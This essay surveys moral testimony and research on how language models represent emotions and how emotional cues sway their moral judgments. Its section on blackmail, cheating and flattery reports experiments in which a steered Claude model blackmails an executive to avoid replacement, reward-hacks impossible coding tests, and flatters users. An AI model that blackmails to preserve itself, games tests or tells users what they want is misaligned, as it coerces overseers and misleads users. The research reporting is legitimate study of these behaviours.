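*In defense of moral testimony* (Sliwa 2012) argues that moral testimony is no more problematic than any other kind. In one example, a couple planning their wedding wonder whether it would be fair to ask the richer set of parents to pay more. They would benefit from a yes, so they sensibly ask a friend whose judgment they trust. Other people may also be better at noticing certain wrongs. A student from a minority group may be able to tell that a joke is racist when her white classmates, who also oppose racism, are unsure. If they take her word for it, they benefit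 from what her experience has taught her.

Sliwa thinks the examples are troubling for other reasons. A man who phones a friend to ask whether he should ruin his suit to save a drowning child is alarming because he needs to ask. Eleanor's question is harder, and thoughtful people disagree about it, so another friend who is just as reliable in general might have told her the opposite. Similarly, when experts disagree about whether a Monet is genuine, its owner can't settle the question by trusting one of them.

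Fileva still sees a difference between moral and other testimony. People may let a friend calculate a tip just to save themselves the trouble, but they shouldn't let a friend settle a moral question for the same reason. She thinks this is because Western societies generally expect every competent adult to contribute to a shared search for moral truth. Some traditional and religious communities have different expectations and accept deference more readily.

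A community's moral judgments can become less accurate when people defer. Suppose three people each judge a moral question correctly 70% of the time, and their errors are independent. The majority will then be right about 78% of the time. If two of them copy the third, the majority will be right only 70% of the time. Eleanor might make her own beliefs more accurate by deferring to a wise friend, but her community would lose an independent check on that friend. The loss would be smaller if she and the friend shared an upbringing and so tended to make the same mistakes.

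### What can a description pass on?

Even if it is proper to take someone's word on a moral question, the listener may gain only part of what the speaker knows. Suppose an experienced buyer warns a novice about a seller. The novice might gain up to five things.

| | Example | How well words convey it |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict | The seller is untrustworthy | Easily, if the novice trusts the speaker |
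| Reasons | He hurried past a question about delivery dates | As far as the speaker can state them |
| Ability to judge new cases | Recognising a different kind of evasion | Partly, and usually with practice |
| Feeling | Unease on meeting him | Seldom through a bare verdict, better through a detailed account |
| Motive | Wanting to walk away from a tempting deal | Unreliably, unless the novice already has a related concern |

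The experienced buyer may be responding to cues that she can't describe. She can still say that she feels uneasy, and a novice who knows how often her unease has proved right can treat the report as evidence. The novice then gets some of the information without the reasons behind it. A later report of the feeling may also be less informative than the feeling itself.

Jones and Schroeter (2014) observe in *Co-deliberation, Joint Decision, and Testimony about Reasons* that it seems less troubling to accept on someone's word that an act is wrong because it is unjust than to accept simply that it is wrong. Even from such a brief reason, the listener learns what sort of wrong to look for.

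The ability to judge new cases is harder to convey, but a listener may acquire it over time. Sliwa compares moral judgment to reading X-rays. A trainee who asks an experienced colleague about difficult images gets better at reading them herself. The colleague's verdicts act as feedback, so from many varied cases the trainee can learn more than the content of any one verdict. *Moral Understanding and Cooperative Testimony* argues that testimony can be a source of moral understanding when it is cooperative and not mainly deferential. A novice who can ask why one evasive answer is more worrying than another should learn faster than one who only hears warnings.

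### Can advice change how people feel?

In *Changing Minds and Hearts*, Sliwa argues that some testimony can change feelings as well as beliefs. In her main example, Sara has given up a consulting job to look after two toddlers. She is exhausted and resents her partner John, but feels guilty because he works long hours. A friend remarks that Sara works all day too. Sara starts to notice how much she does and wonders whether their arrangement is fair. Her guilt fades, and her vague irritation becomes a sense that John takes her for granted.

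Sliwa says the friend has given Sara a moral perspective, a set of tendencies to notice, compare and feel certain things. The friend conveys it mainly by talking about childcare as work, without arguing for that description. Carmita Wood and the activists who supported her did something similar when they described what happened to her as sexual harassment.

But Sara was already tired and resentful, so her friend's words changed how she interpreted feelings she already had. The same words might have had much less effect on someone who had never looked after a child. Advice can also pass on a misleading perspective. If a woman accepts that a sexual assault was merely "bad sex", she may blame herself and discount her own distress.

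Motives raise a similar difficulty. Howell notes that a person may learn that she ought to give away much of her money without feeling any inclination to do so. *Internalism and pessimism* (2019) argues that testimony can transmit knowledge but can't warrant motivational states such as moral emotions, a claim that conflicts with Wodak's view. A verdict can still motivate someone who already cares about doing what is right. Eleanor might give up meat because she wants to avoid wrongdoing, even if she feels nothing for the animals.

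### Mary and the scholar of grief

The philosopher Frank Jackson introduced the best-known example of knowledge that words may be unable to convey. In his thought experiment, a scientist named Mary has spent her whole life in a black-and-white room and knows every physical fact about colour vision. When she leaves the room and sees something red for the first time, she seems to learn what it is like to see red. Jackson concluded that the physical facts are not all the facts, though he later changed his mind. David Lewis replied that Mary gains abilities, such as imagining and recognising red, but doesn't learn a new fact.

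For a moral counterpart, imagine a scholar who has read everything that mourners and researchers have written about grief but has never lost anyone. When her brother dies, she will learn what grief is like, and she may also learn how bad it is. Suppose she used to think three days off work was generous for a bereaved employee, and now thinks it is cruel. Her grief has changed her view of how employers should treat people.

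However, the scholar may already have had good evidence that three days was too little. Mourners had described being unable to work for weeks, and she hadn't taken them seriously enough. If she had, she might have supported longer leave from the start. She would then have learned from her own grief what grieving is like, but her view about leave wouldn't have changed. So even if words can't convey what a feeling is like, Mary's case doesn't show that they can't convey moral information.

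The scholar would still have trouble interpreting what mourners wrote. People call both bereavement and a stuffy office unbearable, and someone who has known only the office may underestimate the bereavement. She could partly correct for this by looking at what mourners did, such as leaving jobs they loved. But if Lewis is right about abilities, grieving may also help her imagine and recognise grief, including in a colleague who is trying to hide it. That could improve her judgment in cases nobody had described to her.

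*Moral Understanding as Knowing Right from Wrong* argues that firsthand experience is important for moral understanding, and that Hills's list of abilities can't explain why. The scholar probably could have had every ability on the list before her brother died. She could have explained why mourners need time and applied that explanation to new cases, yet still failed to notice when someone in front of her needed time.

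### What stories add

If feelings respond to what people do and suffer, as Fletcher holds, a story should arouse them more easily than a verdict does. Twain shows readers Jim planning to save up and buy his wife and children, so he doesn't have to tell them that slavery is wrong. A memoir of fraud can describe the small signs that came before the loss, including some whose importance the author never realised. A reader may learn from these details even if the author draws no lesson.

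But novelists choose the details and invent the outcomes. *Gone with the Wind* has led many readers to sympathize with slaveholders by describing their hopes and losses. In Greene's terms, a novel can provide bad data and a bad trainer. Memoirists have to stick to real events, but they still decide what to include, and people ruined by a fraudster are more likely to write books about it than people he nearly cheated.

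The evidence that fiction makes readers more empathetic is modest. In 2013, David Kidd and Emanuele Castano reported that reading short passages of literary fiction made people better at identifying emotions from photographs of eyes. Larger attempts to repeat the finding failed. In 2018, David Dodell-Feder and Diana Tamir combined 14 experiments and found that reading fiction improved social cognition, which includes understanding others' thoughts and feelings, by about 0.15 standard deviations, so a typical fiction reader would score higher than about 56% of the comparison group. A larger analysis by Lena Wimmer and colleagues in 2024 also found small benefits.

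These experiments mostly tested how well people understood others soon after reading a short text. A lifetime of novels might do more, but people who read a lot of fiction may have been more interested in others to begin with. Understanding what someone feels is also different from knowing how to treat them. A skilled fraudster, for example, needs to read his victims well. The experiments usually compared fiction readers with people who read nonfiction or nothing, so they don't show whether a novel teaches more about right and wrong than a plain statement of its moral would.

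## What do language models learn about emotion from text?

A large language model, the kind of system behind a chatbot, is a more extreme case than the scholar of grief. It has processed far more writing about loss than she could read in a lifetime, and it has never had a brother to lose. This makes it a good test of secondhand inheritance. Researchers can also record and alter its internal activity much more precisely than a human reader's.

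### Why predicting text requires knowledge of emotion

Developers first train a language model on a vast amount of text, most of it written by people, in a stage called pretraining. At each point in the text, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. Training then adjusts the model to give a higher probability to the token that actually came next.

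Suppose a woman in a story is at home when she hears a noise downstairs. If she is frightened, she reaches for her phone in the next sentence 80% of the time. If she is expecting her son, she does so only 5% of the time. A model that can distinguish the two situations can give roughly the right probability in each. Otherwise, it has to use a probability in between and will predict both stories badly.

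*Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), a research summary from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, gives similar examples. An angry customer writes a different message from a satisfied one, and a character consumed by guilt makes different choices from one who feels vindicated. Writers often leave such feelings unstated, so a model predicts text better if it can infer them from the situation. In an account of a fraud, for example, it helps to connect a hurried answer with unease, and unease with what the buyer does next.

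During a second stage called post-training, developers train the model to write a helpful assistant's replies. They can't specify how the assistant should behave in every situation, so the model may fall back on what it learned about people during pretraining. Anthropic compares the model to a method actor, whose beliefs about a character's emotions affect the performance.

### Emotion vectors and steering

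A model processes each token in a series of layers, and each layer produces a long list of numbers called activations. Google's Gemma 2 27B has 46 layers, each producing 4,608 activations per token. A single activation seldom has a clear meaning, so researchers look for directions, which are patterns of change across the whole list.

Suppose a model has only two numbers in its list. They average (3, 1) when the model processes stories about frightened people, and (1, 1) across stories about all kinds of emotion. The difference, (2, 0), is the emotion vector for fear. A passage activates this vector by raising the first number, and the second number has no effect on the activation.

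An emotion vector might become active before some behaviour without contributing to it. To test whether it contributes, researchers use steering, adding a multiple of the vector to the activations while the model runs. In the two-number model, adding half the fear vector would change (1, 4) to (2, 4). If steering changes the output systematically, the vector has some influence on it.

Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, applied these methods to Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. They chose 171 emotion words, including "happy", "afraid" and "brooding", and 100 topics, such as a student losing a scholarship or a neighbour wanting to put up a fence. The model wrote 12 stories for each combination of emotion and topic, or 205,200 in all. They told it not to use the emotion word or its direct synonyms, so each story had to convey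 the feeling through actions, speech, bodily sensations and circumstances.

The researchers fed the stories back into the model and recorded its activations from the 50th token onward, by which point the emotion should have been apparent. To get a vector for each emotion, they averaged its activations and subtracted the average across all emotions. The stories for every emotion covered the same topics, so the vectors could not simply represent topics such as fences or scholarships.

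Other confounds were still possible, so the researchers also recorded activations during emotionally neutral dialogues. They found the main directions in which these activations varied, enough to account for half the variation, and removed them from the emotion vectors. The main findings were similar without this step, but the measurements were noisier.

### A dangerous dose

To check that the emotion vectors respond to more than frightening words, Sofroniew and colleagues wrote messages in which only a number changed. In one, a user says they took a dose of Tylenol, a brand of paracetamol, for back pain. As the dose increased from safe to life-threatening, activity just before the model's reply rose for the "afraid" vector and fell for the "calm" vector.

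In another version, the user feels great, says the pain is gone and asks for help getting more Tylenol. The "terrified" vector was more active at a dose of 8,000 milligrams than at 1,000, even though the user expressed no fear. The difference appeared only in later layers, after the model had combined the number with the rest of the message.

This resembles the buyer's unease, which also indicates a danger that nobody has mentioned. But plenty of published text explains that too much paracetamol is dangerous, so the experiment doesn't show that a model can pick up warning signs that people respond to but never write down.

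### Valence in the model

Sofroniew and colleagues also looked for the main differences among the 171 vectors. They used principal component analysis, which finds the direction in which a set of vectors varies most, then the direction that accounts for most of the remaining variation, and so on. The first component accounted for about a quarter of the variation and ran from fear and panic to joy and optimism. For 45 emotions that people had rated in an earlier study, it correlated with the valence ratings at 0.81. The second component correlated at 0.66 with arousal, which is how intense or activated an emotion is.

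Similar patterns appear in other models. Hollowell (2026), in *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model*, repeated the analysis on a version of Gemma 2 27B that had only been pretrained. The correlation with valence was 0.72, so a model can acquire this structure without being trained as a friendly assistant.

The correlation is less impressive than it sounds, because Hollowell obtained 0.48 using only the fixed list of numbers that the model assigns to each token before the first layer. These numbers don't depend on context, so part of the structure may just reflect which words tend to occur together. Sofroniew and colleagues did not find the structure surprising either. The changing dose is better evidence that a model connects feelings with situations.

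The vectors are also imprecise. Overall, they were good at finding emotional passages but poor at locating the emotion within them. When Hollowell ran them over ordinary documents, 53% of the vectors peaked on a numeral, a punctuation mark, a blank space or a function word such as "the". But most of the passages that activated "desperate" and "surprised" most strongly had no relevant emotional content, and a patent for a combustion engine ranked highly for both.

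### Do the vectors affect choices?

Sofroniew and colleagues next tested whether the vectors influence the model's preferences. They listed 64 activities and had the model choose one from every pair, presented in both orders. They then gave each activity an Elo score, a rating from chess that rises with each win. Being trusted with something important to someone scored 2,465, formatting data into tables scored 1,374, and helping to defraud elderly people of their savings scored 583.

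The researchers also measured how active each vector was while the model processed a description of each activity. Activation of the "blissful" vector correlated with the activities' Elo scores at 0.71, and activation of the "hostile" vector at −0.74. They then steered the model on half of the activities. Adding the "blissful" vector raised an activity's score by 212 points on average, and adding the "hostile" vector lowered it by 303.

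On the usual Elo scale, an activity that gained 212 points would win about 77% of its comparisons with an activity it had previously equaled in rating, while one that lost 303 would win about 15%. Across the 35 vectors tested, each vector's steering effect closely matched its original correlation with preference (r = 0.85).

The vectors therefore influence choices much as learned values do, although critics dispute whether they amount to functional valence. Steering could also work by changing how the model interprets an activity. With the "hostile" vector added, the model might interpret formatting a table as doing something nasty to someone and avoid it for that reason.

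The model's preferences came from post-training as well as from human writing. Before post-training, its choices were broadly similar, but it was more willing to choose unsafe and harmful tasks. Its later reluctance to help a fraudster is therefore partly due to its developers.

### Blackmail, cheating and flattery

Steering also changed how the model behaved in more complicated situations. In one test, the model played Alex, an email assistant at a fictional company. Alex learns from company emails that another AI system will soon replace it and that Kyle, the executive in charge, is having an affair. The researchers used an early version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 because the released version too often recognised the scenario as a test.

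They also gave the model seven programming tasks with tests that no honest solution could pass. One task required code that added up a list of numbers impossibly fast. The lists in the tests happened to be evenly spaced, so the model could pass with a formula that gives wrong answers for other lists. Researchers call this reward hacking, which means satisfying the measure of success without achieving the task's purpose.

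| Test | Steering | Rate of misconduct |
|---|---|---|
| Blackmail | None | 22% |
| | Towards "desperate" | 72% |
| | Away from "calm" | 66% |
| | Towards "calm" or away from "desperate" | 0% |
| Reward hacking | Strongly towards "desperate" | About 70% |
| | Strongly away from "desperate" | About 5% |
| | Strongly away from "calm" | About 65% |
| | Strongly towards "calm" | About 10% |

Steering towards "happy" and steering towards "sad" both made blackmail less common, so valence alone doesn't explain these results. If it did, steering towards "sad" should have made blackmail more common. Sadness and desperation are both unpleasant, but people write about them leading to very different behaviour. A single number for how good or bad a situation is, like the one in the update rule, couldn't represent this difference.

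Other emotions had more complicated effects. Moderate steering toward "angry" increased blackmail, but under strong steering the model told the whole company about the affair, which destroyed its leverage over Kyle. Steering away from "nervous" also increased blackmail, and the model expressed fewer moral reservations in its written reasoning. In this case, the representation of an unpleasant feeling seems to have restrained the model.

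Steering the model towards "loving", "happy" or "calm" made it more sycophantic, meaning more inclined to tell users what they wanted to hear. When a user believed that their paintings predicted the future, the unsteered model politely suggested coincidence and selective memory, but when steered towards "loving" it called the paintings a gift. Steering away from "loving" made the model blunter, and in general it became harsher as it became less sycophantic. As with sympathy for Sheri, the sick girl on the waiting list, concern for the person at hand can crowd out something else that matters, in this case the truth.

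It is less clear that "desperate" represents an emotion. *Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?* (2026) argues that desperation and cheating may both be consequences of the model responding to its situation. One of its arguments is that steering towards "desperate" increased cheating without making the model's writing sound desperate. The steering results show that the vector is more than a by-product, but not exactly what it represents, since stories about desperate people are usually also about people who have run out of good options.

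*Breaking Bad* (2026) identifies a related direction that represents a task going badly. Steering along it also raised and lowered cheating on impossible programming tasks, but its effects differed from those of desperation. When the researchers turned it down, in runs where the model did not cheat, it kept making honest attempts until it reached the submission limit.

The model has learned something about how people behave under pressure. That matters more here than whether it stores this knowledge as a fact about desperation or about situations that make people desperate.

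### Whose emotion is it?

Sofroniew and colleagues found no lasting emotional state in the model like that of a person who has just had terrible news and stays sad while reading a cheerful email. The model's emotion vectors mostly track whichever emotion is most relevant to the next few words. When the assistant writes a story, they track the character's emotions, and they may return to tracking the assistant's when the story ends.

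The model represents the current speaker's emotion along one set of directions and the other party's along another, nearly unrelated set. It uses the same two sets whether the speaker is the user, the assistant or an invented character, so neither set is specific to the assistant.

The researchers also looked for a lasting representation of what a speaker feels, even when the speaker hides it or talks about something else. They trained a classifier to choose among 15 emotions. Its accuracy ranged from 39% to 83% across different kinds of dialogue, compared with about 7% for guessing. But the ordinary documents that activated it most strongly had little emotional content, so the classifier had probably learned quirks of the training dialogues.

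A lasting state could exist in a form these methods miss. The model can also look back at earlier parts of a conversation, so it may reconstruct an emotion when needed without keeping it active. In one experiment, a user planning an anniversary party first said the marriage was going either well or badly. The words about the party were identical in both cases, but the "happy" vector was much more active before the reply when the marriage was going well.

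The vectors lack a lasting state, so they are a poor model of human moods, but they can still carry information. The buyer's unease is useful because it responds to this seller's answer, and it would be less useful if it lingered into her next meeting.

### Good news and bad news

In *Negative Before Positive*, Venkatesh (2026) examined where models process valence, and whether they respond to good and bad outcomes or only to emotional topics. The study tested three small models with sets of three messages. In one set, the writer has been accepted into a dream PhD programme, has been rejected from it, or has just received an email about it. Each message's score depended on whether the model's next word was more likely to be one like "congratulations" or one like "sorry" or "noted".

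Compared with the neutral message, good news raised the score and bad news lowered it in 69%, 80% and 85% of the sets for the three models, whereas a model that recognised only the topic should react the same way to acceptance and rejection.

This control rules out topic as an explanation, but it doesn't fully rule out a simple response to words, since "rejected" is bad news almost anywhere. Some sets were harder, such as one in which a biopsy "came back positive" and a usually cheerful word meant bad news.

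Venkatesh used activation patching to find the layers responsible. He ran a model on the neutral message, replaced its activations at one layer with those from the good or bad news, and measured how much the score changed. The most influential layer was typically 14% to 27% of the way through the model for bad news and 53% to 66% for good news.

Venkatesh notes a loose resemblance to the way animals process threats faster than rewards. His simpler explanation is that words such as "failed" and "denied" are easy to recognise without much context.

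The pattern may not be general. Van der Ben, Baur and colleagues (2026) found in *Where Do Models Find Happiness?* that the main component of the emotion vectors in Google's Gemma-4-E4B matched human valence ratings best in fairly early layers, at up to 0.83, and that the match then faded. Apertus-8B showed almost no match in the first half of its layers but later reached 0.76. They and Venkatesh measured different things, so their results don't contradict his, but they give little reason to expect valence in the same place in every model.

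### Does valence depend on the language?

If models learn about emotion from text, what they learn should depend on who wrote it. In *AI shares emotion with humans across languages and cultures*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) studied how two models process emotion words in English and Chinese. They found features (interpretable patterns in a model's activity) common to both languages. These shared features predicted people's valence ratings of thousands of words about as well as the models' full set of features did. But predictors trained on one language were less accurate for the other.

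*Emotions Where Art Thou* (2025) also reports that models represent emotions in similar ways across languages and styles of writing. Its sources include English tweets, Hindi short stories and German plays from the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries.

*A Shared Valence Axis Across Modern LLMs and Human EEG* (2026) reports less encouraging results. It compares valence directions by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones. The similarity was 0.47 between English and Spanish but only 0.16 between English and French. A model trained mainly on English performed no better than chance on stories in Japanese, Arabic and Russian, whereas a multilingual model did well.

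In *From Monolingual to Bilingual* (2025), researchers tried to read the valence of words from the activations of a large Chinese model, Qwen2.5-72B. They were right almost always for English and more than 85% of the time for Chinese, but less than 75% for Dutch. Dutch is much closer to English than Chinese is, so a likely explanation is that the model had seen far less Dutch.

Differences between languages may also reflect differences in what people write about. In *Supervised Semantic Differential for Cross-Cultural Concept Analysis*, Sikora, Lenartowicz and Plisiecki (2026) compared English with Polish and French using word embeddings, which represent words by the words that appear near them. The valence directions were very similar for English and Polish (about 0.88) and somewhat less similar for English and French (0.69 to 0.80). Arousal varied more, with closer links to violence and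 illness in Polish and to leisure and visual beauty in English, although some of the contrasts came from peculiarities of the texts.

A community that writes little, or whose writing seldom reaches the training data, will pass on less to a language model of what its members' feelings have taught them. This matters for the outlaw emotions Jaggar describes, because the people who have them often have the least opportunity to publish.

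### From feelings on the page to harm in the world

Language models have detailed knowledge of what situations make people feel, and they use it in choosing what to write. That knowledge may not track harm as well as the original feelings did, because models are trained to predict how people react in writing, whether or not the reaction is justified. A model trained only on the letters and newspapers of Huck Finn's neighbours would correctly predict guilt about helping a slave escape, even though that guilt would be a terrible guide to who was being harmed.

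Even when the original feelings were accurate, the written record may not be representative. In the hypothetical set of 1,000 deals, buyers felt uneasy before 60 betrayals and 135 honest deals, so an uneasy buyer had a 31% risk of being cheated. Suppose half of the uneasy buyers who were cheated write about it, but only 2% of those who were treated honestly do. There would then be 30 accounts of justified unease and two or three of false alarms. A model that treated these accounts as typical would put the risk at more than 90%. It could correctly describe how evasive sellers make buyers feel, but it would greatly overestimate how often such sellers cheat.

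## Do emotional cues improve or distort the moral judgments of language models?

Suppose a buyer tells a chatbot that she backed out of a deal at the last minute, and asks whether that was wrong. If she says the seller made her uneasy, the chatbot has a reason to judge her less harshly, because her unease is some evidence that he was hiding something. Sadness about the weather would give it no such reason. A model that has learned about feelings from human writing could react to irrelevant feelings or miss relevant ones, and researchers have reported both errors.

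### One added emotion

In *Do Emotions Influence Moral Judgment in Large Language Models?*, Saim and Jiang (2026) tested whether a single emotion in a narrator's account changes a model's verdict. They took 4,678 one-line situations from "Am I the Asshole?", a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask who was at fault. They chose situations involving contested norms, such as buying a purebred puppy from a breeder instead of adopting one from a shelter.

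For each situation, GPT-5.1 picked one positive and one negative emotion from a list of 12 and added each to a separate copy of the sentence, usually with a short phrase such as "Feeling joy" or "Feeling remorse". It gave no reason for the emotion. Seven models then rated the original and both altered versions from 1 (completely unacceptable) to 7 (completely acceptable).

The researchers did the same with 1,008 hard cases about what people deserve. These come in groups of four similar claims, two reasonable and two unreasonable. For example, a woman may be justified in expecting her boyfriend to take her to dinner because it's their anniversary, but not because she cheated on him. The researchers gave every claim in a group the same pair of emotions and checked whether this reversed a model's ranking of the reasonable and unreasonable claims.

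| | Shift from a positive emotion | Shift from a negative emotion | Rankings reversed by a negative emotion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3-8B | +1.21 | −1.15 | 19% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | +0.92 | −0.52 | 20% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | +0.79 | +0.12 | 16% |
| Qwen-3-30B | +0.64 | +0.15 | 4% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | +0.47 | −0.45 | 7% |
| GPT-5.1 | +0.12 | −0.24 | 3% |
| Gemini-3-Flash | −0.12 | −0.17 | 4% |
| Four human raters | +0.20 | +0.25 | Not tested |

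The shifts are for the contested situations, and the reversals are for the claims about what people deserve. A number such as 8B gives a model's size in billions of parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Smaller models' judgments generally shifted more, while those of GPT-5.1 and Gemini-3-Flash hardly shifted. Shifts were about as large in situations where most people agree on the norm, so they were not limited to hard questions.

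Some of the reversals are probably noise. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (van Nuenen and Sachdeva, 2026) found that four other models gave a different judgment in 4% to 13% of cases when they judged the same forum post again. By that rough standard, reversal rates of 3% to 7% mean little, but rates of 16% to 20% are harder to dismiss as noise. The instructions may also have inflated the shifts, because Saim and Jiang showed each model all three versions together and asked it to consider how much the emotions changed the rating.

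The comparison with people is weaker than the comparison between models because only four people took part, and they rated just 100 situations. Negative emotions lowered one person's average rating by 0.26 points and raised another's by 0.85. On average, people's ratings moved about as far as GPT-5.1's, but people did not consistently count unpleasant feelings against the narrator. Human ratings are also a poor standard for contested questions. In *The Pluralistic Moral Gap*, Russo, Nozza and colleagues compared models with people on 1,618 real dilemmas and found that the models reproduced human judgments only when people largely agreed.

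### Remorse as evidence

Remorse, though unpleasant, led most models and all four human raters to rate an act as more acceptable. Relief often lowered models' ratings even though it is a pleasant emotion. When Saim and Jiang left out these two emotions, the average effect of negative emotions on Qwen-3-30B changed from +0.15 to −0.38. A model that responded only to how pleasant a word is could not produce this pattern.

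These shifts are not necessarily errors. A man who feels remorse after lying to a friend probably recognises that he wronged her, and may be less likely to do it again. Saim and Jiang suggest that relief counts against a narrator because it implies she expected trouble and knew she was doing something wrong. Both feelings are evidence about the person, much as willingness to push the man off the footbridge was for Railton's students. They are weaker evidence of whether the act was permissible. The rating scale blurs this distinction because its top score covers both acceptable and praiseworthy conduct.

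Some of the added phrases also changed what the narrator seemed to be doing. In one situation, a parent cut a teenage daughter off from the internet. This would sound like punishment if done "out of anger" and like protection if done "out of compassion." On Arpaly's account of moral worth, such motives affect how much credit a person deserves. Compassion raised ratings more than any other positive emotion, and anger and disgust lowered them, a pattern that a careful reader's ratings would partly share.

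Anger's effect on claims about what people deserve is harder to defend. Anger lowered the ratings of reasonable claims by about 1.5 points in Qwen-3-8B and 2 points in Qwen-3-30B. People who don't get what they are owed have good reason to be angry, so their anger shouldn't count against the claim.

Models also respond to how narrators present themselves. When van Nuenen and Sachdeva added a sentence such as "I don't think I did anything wrong here" to forum posts, models often blamed the narrator more. Together with the effect of remorse, this suggests that models favour contrite narrators. Contrition is some evidence of good character, but people can learn to sound sorry when they are guilty, and someone who is innocent has good reason to deny doing wrong.

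### Whose feeling is it?

Saim and Jiang interpret their results through affect-as-information theory, which is about people using their own feelings as evidence. But in their experiment, the narrator has the feeling and the model makes the judgment. In the disgust experiments, the participant smelled something foul and then judged a thief who had not smelled it. A closer human parallel to Saim and Jiang's experiment would ask people to judge a thief who felt disgusted.

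Shaw, Hahn and colleagues (2026), in *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?*, came closer to the original experiments. They gave models a short text in which "you" have an unrelated experience, such as a pleasant picnic, getting ready for work or a foul smell, and "later" face a moral choice. One easy case asked whether to help the victim of a hit-and-run.

In the easy cases, unpleasant texts made Llama-3.2-3B over 30 percentage points less likely on average to choose the right action. But it did worse after any added text, even a pleasant one. Compared with neutral texts, unpleasant ones made the models at most slightly more than 10 points less likely to choose the right action. Unpleasant texts also made most models more disapproving of other people's conduct, but GPT-4.1's judgments hardly changed.

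Shaw and colleagues compare this with human psychology, but the effect of incidental disgust on people's moral judgments nearly disappeared when Landy and Goodwin corrected for unpublished studies. Small models may therefore be swayed more by reading about a bad smell than people are by smelling one. Telling the models to ignore irrelevant context did not reliably make them less sensitive to it, and made two of them more sensitive.

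Letting models reason before answering reduced the effect but did not remove it, and Qwen3-4B's written reasoning suggests why. Its reasoning about a user with an untidy roommate included the possibility that the user was in a bad mood and how this could influence their decision. Considering mood is a sensible way to predict what someone will do, which is what pretraining rewards, but it does not establish what the person ought to do.

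### Feelings that models miss

An earlier study, *Normative Evaluation of Large Language Models with Everyday Moral Dilemmas* (2025), seems to find the opposite problem. Sachdeva and van Nuenen gave 10,826 full posts from the same forum to seven models, including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and had each model give a verdict and a one-paragraph explanation. They then used trained classifiers to detect six themes in the explanations, including fairness, harm and feelings. The models mentioned feelings less than any other theme, and less often than the Reddit users who commented on the posts.

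In one Reddit post, a woman refused to go into a shop to buy an emergency contraceptive for her 18-year-old sister, who has social anxiety. The top comment condemned her because the sister's whole future might be at stake. Most of the models discussed only whether anxious people should face their fears and overlooked how serious the consequences could be for the sister. Only two of the seven models put all the blame on the woman. The researchers chose this post partly because the models disagreed about it, so it may not be typical.

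Saim and Jiang contrast these results with their own, but both can be true, because a model could easily overreact to a named emotion and still miss one it has to infer. Saim and Jiang's narrators named the emotion outright in a single line. In the contraceptive post, nobody says that the sister is frightened of getting pregnant, so a reader has to infer it from what she asked for.

Suppose a feeling matters in 100 posts and is irrelevant in another 100, and narrators name the feeling in 30 posts of each kind. A model that reacts only to named feelings will miss the feeling in 70 posts where it matters and react to it in 30 where it doesn't, so critics could fairly call the model both insensitive and oversensitive.

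The two studies also differ in that Saim and Jiang measured ratings, while Sachdeva and van Nuenen counted themes in explanations. A feeling can influence a verdict without appearing in the explanation. However, verdicts differed when explanations mentioned feelings. Claude Haiku, for example, was nearly 30% less likely to clear the narrator in those cases.

The models in the earlier study are also much older. The experiment with the rising dose of paracetamol shows that a newer model can connect a situation with fear when nobody mentions being afraid. Newer models may therefore miss fewer unstated feelings, though that experiment did not test the model's moral judgments.

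### When one kind of good leaks into another

Models may shift their moral ratings in response to pleasant words because they represent different kinds of goodness in similar ways. In *Value Entanglement*, Cho, Li and Leshinskaya (2026) looked for this overlap using 17 sentences about actions ranging from donating a kidney to selling fake cancer medicine, each written in four versions with different numbers of grammatical errors. A second set of 68 sentences kept the grammar correct but included an irrelevant object near each action, such as a $25 or a $7,500 watch on a nurse's wrist.

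People's ratings of morality and grammar had a correlation of only 0.05, compared with 0.46 for the model Qwen2.5 7B. On a scale from −10 to 10, the model rated the grammar of a sentence about spending retirement savings on clean water for villages at 9.29. It rated the grammar of an equally grammatical sentence about abandoning children at a rest stop at −3.77. Its estimates of what the objects were worth correlated at 0.73 with how moral the action was, and at no more than 0.30 with the actual price.

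The problem was mostly absent in large commercial models, though the small GPT-5.4 nano showed it for prices (0.46). Unusual wording does not explain the problem, because the link between morality and grammar remained when the researchers matched sentences for how predictable they were. Post-training does not seem necessary for it either, since models that had only been pretrained showed similar overlap in their internal activity.

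Cho and colleagues then found the direction in the model's activity that represented morality and reversed the activity along it. At the layer where this worked best, the correlation between Qwen2.5 7B's price ratings and real prices rose from 0.20 to 0.55. Its grammar ratings also improved at some layers. These improvements are good evidence that moral content had been interfering with both kinds of rating.

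However, the effect went only one way. Bad grammar and expensive watches did not affect the models' moral ratings, which closely matched people's. The study shows that some models confuse kinds of value, but not that this confusion distorts their moral judgments. It did not test emotion words, which may be harder to separate from morality than price is.

### Emotions in an agent's own decisions

Other researchers have tried to influence a model's own emotional state, which is more like putting a person in a mood. In *Can Induced Emotion Bias LLM Behaviors in Sequential Decision Making?*, Ho, Zhu and colleagues (2026) had models imagine a scene that would cause happiness, sadness, anger or anxiety, and then play the Iowa gambling task. The models learned to prefer the good decks, but the induced emotions had no significant effect on average.

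Anger changed how some models explored. In the simplest set-up, where the model saw only a record of past rounds, an angry scene made Qwen2.5-7B settle on one deck about 11 rounds earlier and made GPT-oss-20b settle later. Neither change reliably led to better or worse choices afterwards. Anger mostly affected how soon models stopped exploring, whereas a somatic marker, on Damasio's account, should have steered them away from particular decks.

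Steering a model's internal activity can have larger effects. For example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 became more willing to blackmail when steered towards desperation. In *How Emotion Shapes the Behavior of LLMs and Agents*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2026) steered Qwen3-8B along three dimensions of emotion: valence, arousal and dominance (a sense of being in control). An agent built on the model then planned and carried out multi-step tasks. Compared with a neutral setting, its success rate was 16.0% higher with slightly unpleasant valence, 16.7% higher with mild arousal and 28.0% higher with mild dominance. Stronger settings generally made the agent perform worse.

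Slightly unpleasant valence also made the model 52.7% less likely to give unsafe answers to prompts designed to elicit them. To check that the effects came from emotion, Sun and colleagues steered randomly chosen features in a logic test, and performance varied 70.9% less than with emotion steering. But the reported gains come from the best of several settings they tried, so they may shrink on new tasks.

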